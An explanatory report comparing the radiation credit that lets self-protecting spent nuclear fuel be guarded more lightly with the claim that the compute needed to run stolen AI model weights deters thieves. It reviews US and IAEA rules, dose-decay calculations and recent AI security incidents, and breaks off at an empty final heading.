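# Radiation around spent fuel and the compute needed to run stolen AI weights: when a built-in barrier can replace guarding

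## Spent fuel, model weights and the barriers built into them

Nuclear security protects nuclear material from theft and sabotage, mostly with fences, alarms, guards and background checks. Spent fuel also has a built-in barrier, because after years in a reactor it gives off enough radiation to kill a person who stands beside it without shielding. Nuclear rules therefore allow lighter protection for it. Some writers on artificial intelligence make a similar argument about the largest AI models. Running one takes a great deal of computing hardware, so they argue that most thieves would get little from a stolen copy.

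The radiation around spent fuel and the hardware needed to run stolen model weights are both built-in barriers, meaning properties of the thing itself that hinder a thief without guards or locks. When a rule requires less protection because of such a barrier, the reduction is called a credit. Whoever grants a credit assumes that the barrier will be as effective as the guards it replaces.

### Plutonium, enriched uranium and the three categories

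A nuclear weapon needs material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent uranium-235, compared with about 0.7 percent in natural uranium. Producing plutonium takes reactors and chemical separation plants, while highly enriched uranium takes enrichment plants, and so far only states have managed to make either. A group that steals the finished material skips this work, which is why theft worries governments so much. Fresh uranium and sealed plutonium also do little to keep anyone away before they go into a reactor, because they give off little penetrating radiation. Workers handle them at close range with fairly modest precautions.

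The amount of protection depends on the type and quantity of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that oversees civil nuclear material, recommends that states sort unirradiated material into three categories. For uranium, only the mass of uranium-235 counts toward the quantity.

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
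| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 5 kg | over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | none | 10 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

The IAEA asks the operator to keep Category III material in an area with controlled access. Category II material belongs in a protected area, behind a physical barrier with equipment that detects intruders. Category I material belongs in an inner area within the protected area, where nobody works alone and guards are ready to respond at any hour.

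The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses much the same thresholds and has a formula for mixtures. The formula adds the grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233 (another weapon-usable isotope). A total of 5,000 or more is Category I, which requires the strictest protection. A store with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium totals 5,500, so it falls in Category I even though neither material would reach that category by itself.

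These thresholds rank material by how far it would take a thief towards a weapon. A credit for radiation accounts for how hard the material is to carry off, which the thresholds do not measure.

### What a reactor does to fuel

When uranium nuclei split inside a reactor, they leave behind lighter atoms called fission products, many of them intensely radioactive. Some emit gamma rays, which pass through clothing, skin and thin metal; stopping them takes metres of water or thick steel and concrete. Spent fuel, which is fuel removed from a reactor after use, contains these fission products and also plutonium, which forms from some of the uranium during operation. In ordinary power-reactor fuel the plutonium share is around 1 percent, so an assembly with 450 kg of uranium ends up with 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, more than twice the Category I threshold for the separated metal. Some research reactors,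 the small reactors used for science and training, run on highly enriched uranium, and a good part of it remains in the spent fuel.

The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs from radiation. One gray is one joule per kilogram, or 100 rad. The sievert adjusts that figure for how much biological harm each type of radiation causes, and 1 sievert equals 100 rem. For gamma rays the adjustment factor is one, so 1 gray, 100 rad, 1 sievert and 100 rem all describe roughly the same exposure. An average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and US rules limit a radiation worker to 5 rem a year.

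Rem and sievert measure a dose, the total a person has received. The dose rate is the dose received per hour at a stated distance from the source. A dose rate without a distance means little, since the rate falls as a person steps back, and the figures for spent fuel also assume that no shielding stands in between. Dose is dose rate multiplied by time:

$$\text{dose (rem)} = \text{dose rate (rem per hour)} \times \text{time (hours)}$$

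*Used Fuel Storage Security* (Durán, Garrett and Garrett, 2010), a conference presentation from two US national laboratories, cites an estimate that power-reactor fuel which has cooled for 15 years would give a person three feet away 450 rem within several minutes. About half the people who receive such a dose die within 30 days. Reaching 450 rem that quickly implies a dose rate of thousands of rem per hour. US rules count material as self-protecting above 100 rem per hour at about one metre, and at that rate the same dose would take four and a half hours. The term "self-protecting" therefore covers materials that differ greatly in the danger they pose to a thief.

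### Weights, training and inference

An AI language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open models, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. To set the weights, a developer trains the model on enormous quantities of text, using software that measures how wrong the model's predictions are and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this process for weeks or months.

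Inference means running the finished model. The model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The chips pass the tokens of a question through the weights, calculate which token should come next, add it to the text and repeat. The weights stay fixed, but they must be in memory that the chips can reach quickly, and a large model needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. The compute barrier is the hardware, power and money needed to run the model usefully.

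Training a model costs far more than any single use of it. In a study of how to secure weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money spent on training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The prices are out of date and both models are long superseded, but the gap between training and inference costs explains why weights attract thieves. Stealing weights avoids the expense of training, just as stealing enriched uranium avoids the expense of enrichment.

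Developers guard weights partly for that commercial reason and partly to keep control of how the model is used. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but a thief with the weights escapes all three. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. The owner cannot meaningfully recover stolen weights either, because finding one copy does not show how many others exist. Some developers publish their weights, and RAND notes that guarding any particular copy of these open-weight models is pointless.

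RAND also listed two things a thief would still need after stealing the weights. One is the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, which RAND considered harder to keep secret than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from them. The other is compute for inference. RAND thought that abuse under these conditions was "eminently feasible", which counts against the hope that compute will hold thieves back. However, the price behind that judgement, half a cent per thousand tokens, makes the thief's task look somewhat easier than it is. It is what a customer pays for a small share of a data centre that someone else has already built and keeps busy. A defender cannot tell from it how many chips must be in place before a stolen model produces its first useful answer.

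Frontier models, the most capable of their time, also take up terabytes of storage, and RAND pointed out that this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. This effect is easy to confuse with the compute barrier, which hinders thieves only after they have taken the copy.

### The record of confirmed thefts

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 contributing experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counted at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had already given the files to selected outsiders, so nobody needed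 to break in.

The closest case to a confirmed theft since then involves Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs models for other businesses. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the company at first reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models. On 9 November the company revised this, saying that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" in a limited set of customer accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company as writing "incomplete models".

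This is not a clear case, because the public accounts do not establish that the intruder took a usable copy or that the unfinished weights would have run, and they do not link the files to a frontier developer. A few news searches up to mid-November 2026 found no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights, but so few searches cannot rule one out.

The Fireworks case also shows that criminals can obtain large amounts of compute without buying any. The company connected the intrusion to LLMjacking, a criminal trade in which thieves hijack a customer's access to a language model and resell it. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day at some victims. Someone who hijacks an account can use both the model and the hardware it runs on, but the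 provider can still cut that person off, which it could not do to someone holding a copy of the weights.

Several other recent cases involve AI secrets without being thefts of weights:

- In January 2026 a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to The Indian Express (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software that train and run large models. His haul, in other words, concerned the hardware side of the compute barrier.
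- In September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation against American models, as eSecurity Planet (2026), in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, reported. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can transfer much of a model's ability while the weights never leave the owner's machines.
- In October 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026), in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, announced charges against an OpenAI employee. The accusation concerns intercepted conversations.

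The short list of known thefts does not show that the compute barrier works. Few people may have tried, ordinary security may have stopped them, or somebody may have succeeded without the owner noticing. Theft of weights is harder to detect than theft of plutonium, because an inventory has a fair chance of showing that two kilograms of plutonium are missing, while copying weights leaves the developer's own set intact. Fireworks took about a month to go from reporting no evidence of access to customers' models to reporting that an intruder had reached some, even though it already knew about the breach and had outside investigators working on it.

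### Two claims and how to test them

Spent fuel is considered self-protecting because a thief cannot approach it, move it and extract anything from it without receiving a ruinous dose of radiation. Durán and colleagues write that, because of this, planners for spent fuel in storage need to worry only about sabotage, not theft.

The claim about AI is that the need for compute protects stolen weights, because most thieves could not run them well enough to do serious harm. Radiation around spent fuel endangers the thief during the theft, and later anyone who tries to separate the plutonium. The need for compute only limits what a thief can do after stealing the weights, and a thief who lacks the hardware can pass the file to someone who has it.

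Anyone asked to grant credit for either barrier needs to know three things about it.

The barrier around spent fuel is measured as a dose rate at a stated distance, which an inspector can check with an instrument. The barrier to using stolen weights is the quantity of chips, power and money needed to run the model, which depends on what the thief wants it to do. Producing a few answers a day takes much less than running thousands of copies around the clock.

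A radiation dose that would deter a burglar may not deter someone who expects to die in the attempt. Similarly, a government may easily afford the hardware to run stolen weights even if a lone hacker could not. RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and skill, and a barrier that stops one group can have no effect on another.

The radiation around spent fuel fades on a schedule that physicists can calculate decades ahead. In older spent fuel, most of the dose comes from caesium-137, which loses half its activity every 30 years, while Durán and colleagues were considering storage for as long as 300 years. The cost of running a model follows no such schedule, because it depends on chip prices, better software and what hardware a thief can get. A thief who cannot afford to run stolen weights this year can store them on a few disks and try again when the hardware is cheaper.

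## When radiation permits lighter guarding

The NRC, the IAEA and the US Department of Energy all accept radiation as a substitute for some protection at about the same dose rate, 100 rem per hour at a metre, but they differ on how much protection it can replace. The IAEA lets a state treat the material as one category lower, while the NRC drops almost every requirement specific to theft.

### The American test

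US rules on guarding nuclear material form Part 73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They bind licensees, meaning the companies, universities and other bodies that hold nuclear material with the NRC's permission. Part 73 has one radiation exemption for Category I quantities and another for Categories II and III, with the same test in both. The government's continuously updated online text, the eCFR's *Licensee fixed site and in-transit requirements for the physical protection*, had these two conditions in July 2026:

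- The material is "not readily separable from other radioactive material".
- Its radiation level exceeds 1 gray (100 rad) per hour at 1 metre from any accessible surface, with no shielding in between.

The first condition excludes uranium that gives a high radiation reading only because it is stored beside a strong radioactive source. The reading would drop as soon as someone moved the uranium away. In spent fuel, the fission products are spread throughout the same solid as the uranium and plutonium, and separating them requires chemical processing behind thick shielding. Part 73 does not define "readily separable", so people could disagree about whether unusual materials meet the condition.

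Older versions of the second condition put the limit at 100 rem per hour at 3 feet, and much of the literature still quotes it that way. The newer wording is slightly stricter, because a metre is about 9 percent farther than 3 feet. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so 100 rem per hour at 3 feet (0.914 metres) becomes

$$100 \times \left(\frac{0.914}{1}\right)^2 \approx 84 \text{ rem per hour at 1 metre}$$

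A fuel element is long, so its reading falls off more gently and the true difference is smaller.

Material that meets both conditions is exempt from all the measures that Part 73 otherwise requires for its category. For Category II, these include a lit area with controlled access, an intrusion alarm, staff screening, badges and locks, escorts for visitors, a watchman on every shift, random searches of vehicles and packages on the way out, and written procedures for responding to a theft. For Category I, the exemption in the eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* removes a much stricter set of security rules and the fitness-for-duty programme, which tests staff for drugs and alcohol and limits fatigue.

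The exemption applies only to self-protecting material, not to other material in the same building. A reactor that keeps 1.5 kg of uranium-235 in fresh, highly enriched fuel near a pool of self-protecting fuel must still guard the fresh fuel as a Category II quantity.

### The IAEA and Department of Energy versions

Under the IAEA's recommendations (INFCIRC/225), fuel with an unshielded dose rate above 1 gray per hour at 1 metre may drop one category below the one it had before irradiation, from Category I to II or from II to III. This radiation credit dates from the 1975 version, according to *Improving RR Security* (Dalnoki-Veress, 2009), a conference presentation on research reactors. The agency issued its first recommendations in 1972 and the first INFCIRC/225 in 1975, and has revised it five times since, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Case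 Lackner, 2025).

Dalnoki-Veress used the fourth revision of the IAEA's recommendations. The fifth and current revision, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), keeps the same reduction. But it has a separate entry for ordinary power-reactor fuel, which is at most Category III when fresh and moves to the stricter Category II once irradiated. A sixth revision is in preparation. In *Strengthening IAEA Recommendations* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, was still urging governments in March 2026 to support its proposals for the new text.

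The US Department of Energy guards its nuclear material under its own orders. As Durán and colleagues described them in 2010, these orders class material as "highly irradiated" if its dose rate is at least 100 rem per hour at 1 metre. They assign such material to Attractiveness Level E, the lowest level on a scale of how useful material is for a weapon, and to Category IV, which is below any category the IAEA or NRC uses.

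The department also supported its number with a calculation. It took 350 rem, the midpoint of the range then thought to kill half the people exposed, and worked out the dose rate that would deliver it within three hours. The result was about 117 rem per hour, which the department rounded to 100. At 100 rem per hour, that dose takes three and a half hours.

### Six kilograms of research reactor fuel

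Suppose a research reactor has 30 fuel elements, each containing 200 grams of uranium-235 at 93 percent enrichment, for a total of 6 kg of uranium-235. The reactor runs long enough to make every element self-protecting but consumes little of the uranium. The table shows how the fuel's status changes and includes a column for the same fuel at a US site other than a reactor, such as a fuel plant.

| State of the fuel | IAEA | NRC, at a research reactor | NRC, at a non-reactor site |
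|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Category I | Category I quantity, guarded under Category II rules plus extra measures | Category I, full requirements |
| Irradiated, above 100 rem per hour | Category II | Exempt from both sets of theft rules | Exempt from the Category I, II and III theft rules |
| Cooled to 100 rem per hour or less | Category I | Same as fresh | Same as fresh |

Part 73 exempts US research reactors, as non-power reactors, from the full Category I requirements, even for fresh fuel. A research reactor with 5,000 grams or more by the NRC formula instead follows the Category II rules and an additional section, 73.60 (reproduced by FindLaw). Both sets of rules exempt fuel whose radiation exceeds the threshold. The Department of Energy's table would put the irradiated fuel in Category IV.

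The IAEA's recommendations still place the irradiated fuel in a protected area. Part 73 requires no theft-specific protection for it at 101 rem per hour but full protection at 99, although the danger to a person beside it is practically the same. The US exemption also applies to each fuel element separately, so if radiation from ten of the 30 elements fell below the threshold, the licensee would have to protect their 2 kg of uranium-235 as a Category II quantity.

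These reactors may have more security than the exemption suggests. According to the NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the agency had research reactors adopt extra measures after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and documented those measures in letters in 2002 and 2003.

### The rule of 1969 and the 23 reactors

In April 1979 the NRC's commissioners heard a briefing on a planned tightening of security, the Safeguards Upgrade Rule. They asked the staff where the 100 rem exemption had come from, whether it was still valid and whom it affected. Harold Denton, who directed the NRC's reactor office, replied in a memo from about 1979.

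Denton, in *Report on the Self-Protection Criterion*, traced the exemption to the first US rule on the physical protection of nuclear material, published in the Federal Register on 9 April 1969. His staff asked colleagues about the reasoning, and they indicated that the number reflected the deterrent effect of radiation and had nothing to do with incapacitating a thief. The early thinking was based on one person attempting a fairly unsophisticated theft. Denton concluded that the number was no longer suited to the threat from armed groups, which the NRC had to plan for by 1979.

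The NRC therefore justified the threshold as a dose rate that should deter a thief, while the Department of Energy justified the same threshold as a rate that would probably kill one within weeks. Dalnoki-Veress describes the IAEA's version as a psychological deterrent too. Under all three versions, a thief could finish a short job before falling ill.

Denton identified research reactors as the facilities affected. The rules then in force exempted fuel in a reactor core, and irradiated fuel removed from it, at any dose rate. The Safeguards Upgrade Rule would end that exemption and exempt only fuel that met the 100 rem test. Denton counted 23 non-power reactors permitted to hold more than a Category I quantity, many of them at universities such as MIT, Michigan and Wisconsin. Their irradiated fuel generally gave off less than 200 rem per hour at 3 feet, and often less than 100, which made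 their claim to the exemption "tenuous".

Denton concluded that some of these reactors "may be operated solely to irradiate the fuel" and so obtain the exemption. A long shutdown would let most of them fall below the threshold, and their owners would then have to meet the new security requirements in full, at a cost he expected to be severe. He named no reactor that was running for this reason, so the memo is stronger evidence of an incentive than of a practice. The rule creates that incentive whenever running a small reactor costs less than hiring guards and installing alarms. An exemption meant to spare owners unnecessary expense then encourages them to run reactors when they otherwise wouldn't need to.

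In *Special Nuclear Material Self-Protection Criteria Investigation*, a Los Alamos study for the NRC, Koelling and Barts (1982) reported that many research reactors lacked the power to irradiate their fuel to the threshold of 100 rem per hour. Their owners had asked the NRC to lower the figure or adopt another test. Readings were much higher at more powerful reactors. At the Michigan and Virginia reactors, which regularly ran at 2 megawatts, the highest reading researchers regularly obtained was about 2,000 rem per hour a month after shutdown. Only six US research reactors ran at higher power.

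Koelling and Barts ranked five alternatives:

1. Base the exemption on the total dose a thief would receive.
2. Base it on the chance of detecting irradiated fuel on the move.
3. Keep 100 rem per hour, but also take account of the fuel's enrichment and mass.
4. Keep the test as it was.
5. Exempt all irradiated fuel.

Their first choice would have measured the barrier more directly than the old test, which the NRC kept. A dose rate at one distance leaves out how long a theft takes and how close the thief has to be. Their first choice would also have made the exemption harder to administer, because two reactors with identical fuel could get different results depending on their building layouts.

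Most of the 23 reactors have since closed or switched to low-enriched fuel, so the incentive now affects few sites in the United States. It can arise wherever an owner can renew a built-in barrier and is allowed lighter guarding for doing so.

### Keeping fuel radioactive while keeping workers safe

Operators must keep workers' radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Dalnoki-Veress notes that the dose from fuel should be as low as possible for safety but as high as possible for security. An unshielded worker standing a metre from fuel at the threshold would reach the US annual limit of 5 rem in three minutes.

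Shielding resolves much of the conflict between deterring thieves and protecting workers. The test for self-protection uses the unshielded dose rate, so fuel under several metres of water can pass while the people working above it receive very little radiation. The conflict returns when someone has to handle or ship the fuel. The usual way to make that work safer is to let the fuel cool first, but this lowers the dose rate that the exemption depends on. Irradiating the fuel again restores the exemption but makes the next handling job more dangerous.

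Proving that fuel qualifies is difficult for the same reason. Denton noted that fuel stored and handled under water is "not readily verifiable as self-protecting". Even a routine check of the dose rate from fuel in a pool takes some work and exposes staff to radiation. In June 1978 the NRC had asked ASTM, a US standards body, for a measurement method that would be accurate enough without exposing staff more than necessary. Researchers from the universities of Virginia and Michigan took readings in place and in air, and Koelling calculated how long fuel from various operating cycles would stay above the threshold.

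### Attempts to change the threshold

The NRC has reconsidered its approach several times since. In 2009 its executive director asked the commissioners, in *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking* (Borchardt 2009), for early direction on grading material partly by how attractive it is to a thief. A year later Durán and colleagues reported that the agency was considering a higher dose rate. The NRC later published *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, a technical case for possible new rules. But the exemption in force in July 2026 still uses the 1969 threshold, converted to metric units.

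Denton's memo suggests one reason for caution, since he warned that any significant increase would push most of the affected reactors out of the exemption. Licensees were asking for a lower number while the staff were questioning whether the existing one was high enough.

The NRC's latest proposal, from June 2026, would replace much of the detailed list for Category II sites with performance requirements, which set the results a licensee must achieve but let it choose the methods. The proposal would also require "prompt" rather than "early" detection and let the commissioners add or remove measures at an individual site according to its risk. The NRC's discussion of Category II and III security includes no change to the radiation exemption. If the exemption stays as it is, self-protecting material would remain outside the Category II rules, so the new power to add measures under those rules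 would not apply to it.

This was still a proposal on 17 July 2026, when the NRC released its *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Political pressure in 2026 was towards fewer requirements. The proposal responds to a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. In February the NRC cited the same order, among other reasons, for abandoning three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and a deep repository, as Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reported.

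### Theft and sabotage

This credit applies only to theft. Part 73 treats radiological sabotage as a separate threat and defines it as a deliberate act against a plant or shipment that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. The fission products that make fuel hard to carry away would also harm people if an explosion or fire released them. An owner who runs a reactor to keep the exemption therefore adds to the material that a saboteur could spread.

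Part 73 uses the same dose rate to lift some security requirements and impose others. Material above 1 gray per hour is exempt from the theft rules, but a shipment of more than 100 grams of irradiated fuel comes under Part 73 if and only if it exceeds that rate. Under the rules on guards' weapons, a site can apply for machine guns on the basis of its Category I material only if that material is at or below the threshold, while spent fuel stores and shipments qualify under separate headings. At research reactors, the exemption from section 73.60 leaves one paragraph in force, which lets the NRC order measures against sabotage at reactors of 2 megawatts or more.

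Operators of power reactors may guard fresh fuel less strictly than irradiated fuel, the reverse of the usual order. According to the NRC, the main security rules at these reactors are designed to protect irradiated fuel from sabotage and are stricter than the rules against theft of Category II and III material. The NRC accepts the lighter theft rules for fresh fuel until the operator brings that fuel under the main rules.

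Spent fuel stores also keep fences and barriers. Under the rules that Durán and colleagues reviewed, a store has to prevent a loss of control that could expose people to more than a set dose. Two physical barriers must stand between an intruder and the fuel: one at the perimeter, and one that is hard to penetrate, such as the storage cask or a building wall. The operator must pay for this protection even when theft is not a concern, so self-protection saves less at such a site than one would expect from the exemption alone.

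The June 2026 proposal would reduce the burden at some stores on different grounds. Operators of dry stores outside an operating reactor's protected area could stop planning against the design basis threat, the standard set of attackers that the NRC requires the most sensitive sites to defeat. The NRC reasons that these sites have no fuelled reactor and that robust casks contain and shield the fuel. This reduction depends on the casks, and the radiation is the hazard they contain.

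Plants that reprocess spent fuel would need both kinds of protection in one place. The fuel is self-protecting when it arrives, but reprocessing removes the fission products whose radiation provides the barrier. *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security* (2025), a US report, proposes a way to categorise the material at these plants. It leaves open how rules against sabotage would combine with rules against theft, and whether the existing self-protection threshold or a future one would apply.

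## Calculating when spent fuel stops being self-protecting

An owner loses the radiation credit on the day the fuel's dose rate drops to 100 rem per hour at one metre. Physicists can estimate that day years ahead if they know the fuel's burnup and mass, the reactor's power density, and the cooling time, which is how long the fuel has been out of the reactor.

### What sets the dose rate

Burnup measures how much the fuel has been used. Research reactor operators usually give it as the percentage of uranium-235 consumed, while power reactor operators give it in megawatt-days of energy released per kilogram of uranium. Fuel with higher burnup contains more fission products and so gives off more radiation.

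At Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, Pond and Matos (1996), in *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection*, calculated dose rates for the flat-plate fuel common in research reactors. They modelled elements with 16, 19 and 23 fuel plates and found that the average dose rate around the sides hardly depended on the design. It depended on the grams of uranium-235 burned, $m$, and on a dose rate per gram, $r$, which falls with the cooling time $T$:

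$$D(T) = m \times r(T)$$

Suppose an element starts with 280 grams of uranium-235 and a high-powered reactor burns 40 percent of it, or 112 grams. Two years after discharge, $r$ is 2.4 rem per hour per gram, so the dose rate at a metre is about 270 rem per hour. After 20 years, $r$ is 0.51 and the dose rate is about 58 rem per hour. An element with half the uranium and the same percentage burnup would have half the dose rate at both times.

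Power density is the power the reactor draws from each kilogram of uranium-235, and it determines how long a given burnup takes. Burning 40 percent of the uranium-235 takes less than four months at the highest power density that Pond and Matos modelled and nearly ten years at the lowest. In the slower case, many of the short-lived fission products decay while the fuel is still in the reactor. Two years after discharge, the slowly burned element therefore gives off about 135 rem per hour, half as much as the quickly burned one. After 20 years the difference is only about 10 percent, because the short-lived products have decayed in both.

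### Why caesium-137 dominates

Fission products with half-lives of days or months emit intense radiation but soon run out. Those with half-lives of many thousands of years decay too slowly to add much to the dose. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30.1 years, so it emits strongly and still lasts for generations. It is also common, because about six in every hundred fissions produce an atom of it. Most of the gamma rays attributed to caesium-137 come from barium-137m, the atom it decays into, which itself decays within minutes.

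Strontium-90 is nearly as common and lasts almost as long. But it and the yttrium it turns into mainly emit beta particles, which are fast electrons, and the fuel itself stops most of them.

For the first few years after discharge, caesium-134 emits more gamma radiation than caesium-137. Pergreffi, Padoani and Meloni (2019), at the Italian research agency ENEA, calculated the contents of a power reactor assembly with 469 kg of uranium and a burnup of 33 megawatt-days per kilogram. At discharge it held about 570 grams of caesium-137 and 61 grams of caesium-134. Based on the decay data that Pond and Matos used, the caesium-134 would emit more than three times as much gamma radiation as the caesium-137. But its half-life is only about two years, so the two isotopes would emit equal amounts about four years after discharge. After 30 years, half of the caesium-137 remains, but only a few milligrams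 of caesium-134.

### A formula for the crossing date

Once caesium-137 provides nearly all the radiation, the dose rate halves every 30.1 years. If it is $D$ today, the number of years until it reaches 100 rem per hour is approximately

$$t = 30.1 \times \log_2\left(\frac{D}{100}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of times the dose rate must halve. For fuel at 1,000 rem per hour, $\log_2(10)$ is about 3.32, so $t$ is about 100 years. Fuel at 2,000 rem per hour needs one more halving, so $t$ is about 130 years. A large difference in today's dose rate therefore makes a fairly modest difference to the date.

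The approximation fails for fuel that has cooled only briefly, because it treats short-lived radiation as though it would last. For the research reactor element at 270 rem per hour, the formula gives another 43 years above the threshold, whereas the full calculation by Pond and Matos gives about five.

The same error affects power reactor fuel. Lloyd, Sheaffer and Sutcliffe of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in *Dose rate estimates from irradiated light-water-reactor fuel assemblies in air* (1994) that the dose rate falls quickly for ten years and by year 15 is about a tenth of its year-one level. Pergreffi and colleagues quote the Livermore figures for an assembly from a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor: about 19,800 rem per hour after one year and 788 after 50. The formula gives about 230 years of self-protection when it starts from the one-year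 figure, but about 140 when it starts from the 50-year figure (the first 50 years plus 90 more).

Durán and colleagues found in 2010 that radiation from power reactor fuel follows the decay of caesium-137 only after about 20 to 30 years, so projecting from an earlier reading requires a full calculation. The formula also fails for material from which a reprocessing plant has removed the caesium.

### Research reactor fuel

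Pond and Matos worked out how long an element that starts with 280 grams of uranium-235 would stay above the threshold after discharge:

| Uranium-235 burned | Lowest power density | Highest power density |
|---|---|---|
| 112 g (40%) | 4 years | 7 years |
| 168 g (60%) | 10 years | 15 years |

Increasing burnup by half more than doubles the time fuel stays self-protecting, because the extra radiation keeps it above the threshold through the steep early decline and into the slow decay of caesium-137. Lightly used fuel may hardly be self-protecting at all. At 20 percent burnup, an element must have lost about 50 grams of uranium-235 to be self-protecting even two years after discharge, but one that began with 200 grams would have lost only 40.

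These dates are sensitive to small corrections. A year earlier, *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection* (Pond and Matos, 1995) had given 6 to 9 years for the 112-gram case and 15 to more than 20 years for the 168-gram case. Pond and Matos then revised how their model grouped gamma rays by energy, which lowered the dose rates in air by 15 percent. With that change, the calculated end of self-protection came two years sooner in the first case and at least five years sooner in the second.

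The dose rate also depends on which side of the element is measured. At one metre from the end, it is only about 26 to 32 percent of the average around the sides. The element that gives off 270 rem per hour from its sides would measure between 70 and 86 rem per hour at its end and fail the test there. Pond and Matos noted that the IAEA's version of the test specified a distance of one metre but no direction. The US wording, "any accessible surface", leaves unclear whether one passing reading is enough or every surface has to pass.

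Pond and Matos also offered a way to check fuel without lifting it out of the pool. They calculated that the dose rate 41.2 cm away in water equals the unshielded dose rate at a metre in air. The detector must be placed carefully because the reading in water changes by about 10 percent with every centimetre. In the 4-year case above, the fuel's dose rate falls by that much in a year, so a detector one centimetre out of place could shift the apparent crossing date by about a year.

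### Power reactor fuel

A power reactor assembly contains far more fuel than a research reactor element and stays above the threshold for much longer. In 2010 Durán and colleagues extended the Livermore curves from 50 years to 200. They found that fuel from pressurised water reactors would fall below the threshold after 120 to 150 years, and fuel from boiling water reactors, the other common type, after about 100.

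They also ran a new calculation with updated methods, and the dose rates were about half as high. Newer factors for converting gamma rays into dose lowered the dose rates by a factor of about 1.5, but the team could not explain the rest of the reduction. Halving the dose rate moves the date when the fuel stops being self-protecting one half-life earlier, or 30 years.

A year later, *Security Issues for Long-Term Storage of Used Fuel* (Durán, Wyss and Jaeger, 2011), a Sandia National Laboratories paper, gave the range as about 70 to 120 years for low-burnup fuel (20 to 35 megawatt-days per kilogram). This is the older range of 100 to 150 years minus 30 years.

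Part of the spread comes from differences in assembly size. At a given burnup, the dose rate is roughly proportional to the assembly's initial uranium mass, which has ranged from 130 to 200 kg in boiling water reactors and from 220 to 490 kg in pressurised water reactors. An assembly with half the uranium stops being self-protecting about 30 years sooner.

Pergreffi and colleagues suggest that the older dose rates may have been too high because radiation protection specialists prefer to overestimate doses, which leads to thicker shielding and safer workers. In a security calculation, overestimating the dose is unsafe because it makes the barrier look stronger and longer-lasting than it is. Anyone who uses a dose rate from a safety document to support a credit should therefore check whether its assumptions tend to overestimate or underestimate the dose.

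By Sandia's range, low-burnup fuel discharged in 1975 would stop being self-protecting between 2045 and 2095. A typical assembly from a pressurised water reactor would then contain enough plutonium to count as a Category I quantity under the NRC formula. In 2010 Durán and colleagues advised against relying on self-protection to set the security requirements for storage lasting up to 300 years. Assemblies at one site will stop being self-protecting at different times, so by 2011 Sandia had developed software that estimates each assembly's status from its uranium loading, burnup and discharge date.

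Modern fuel should stay self-protecting longer, because reactors now get more energy out of each kilogram. The NRC's *Fuel Assembly and Irradiation Parametric Study for Extended-Enrichment and High-Burnup Light-Water Reactor* (2025) puts the current upper limit on that energy at about 62 megawatt-days per kilogram and examines fuel at up to 75. It covers radiation outside storage casks and transport packages, so it does not show when the radiation from a bare assembly would fall below the threshold.

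A rough estimate is still possible because the amount of caesium-137 grows almost in proportion to burnup. Fuel at 62 megawatt-days per kilogram would contain between 1.8 and 3.1 times as much per kilogram as the fuel in the Sandia range, which would keep it self-protecting for about 25 to 50 years longer. Going from 62 to 75 would add another eight years. These estimates are scaled from older fuel and are too uncertain to base a licence on, but they suggest that even the most heavily used fuel would lose the credit well before the end of a 300-year storage period.

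### What a higher threshold would do

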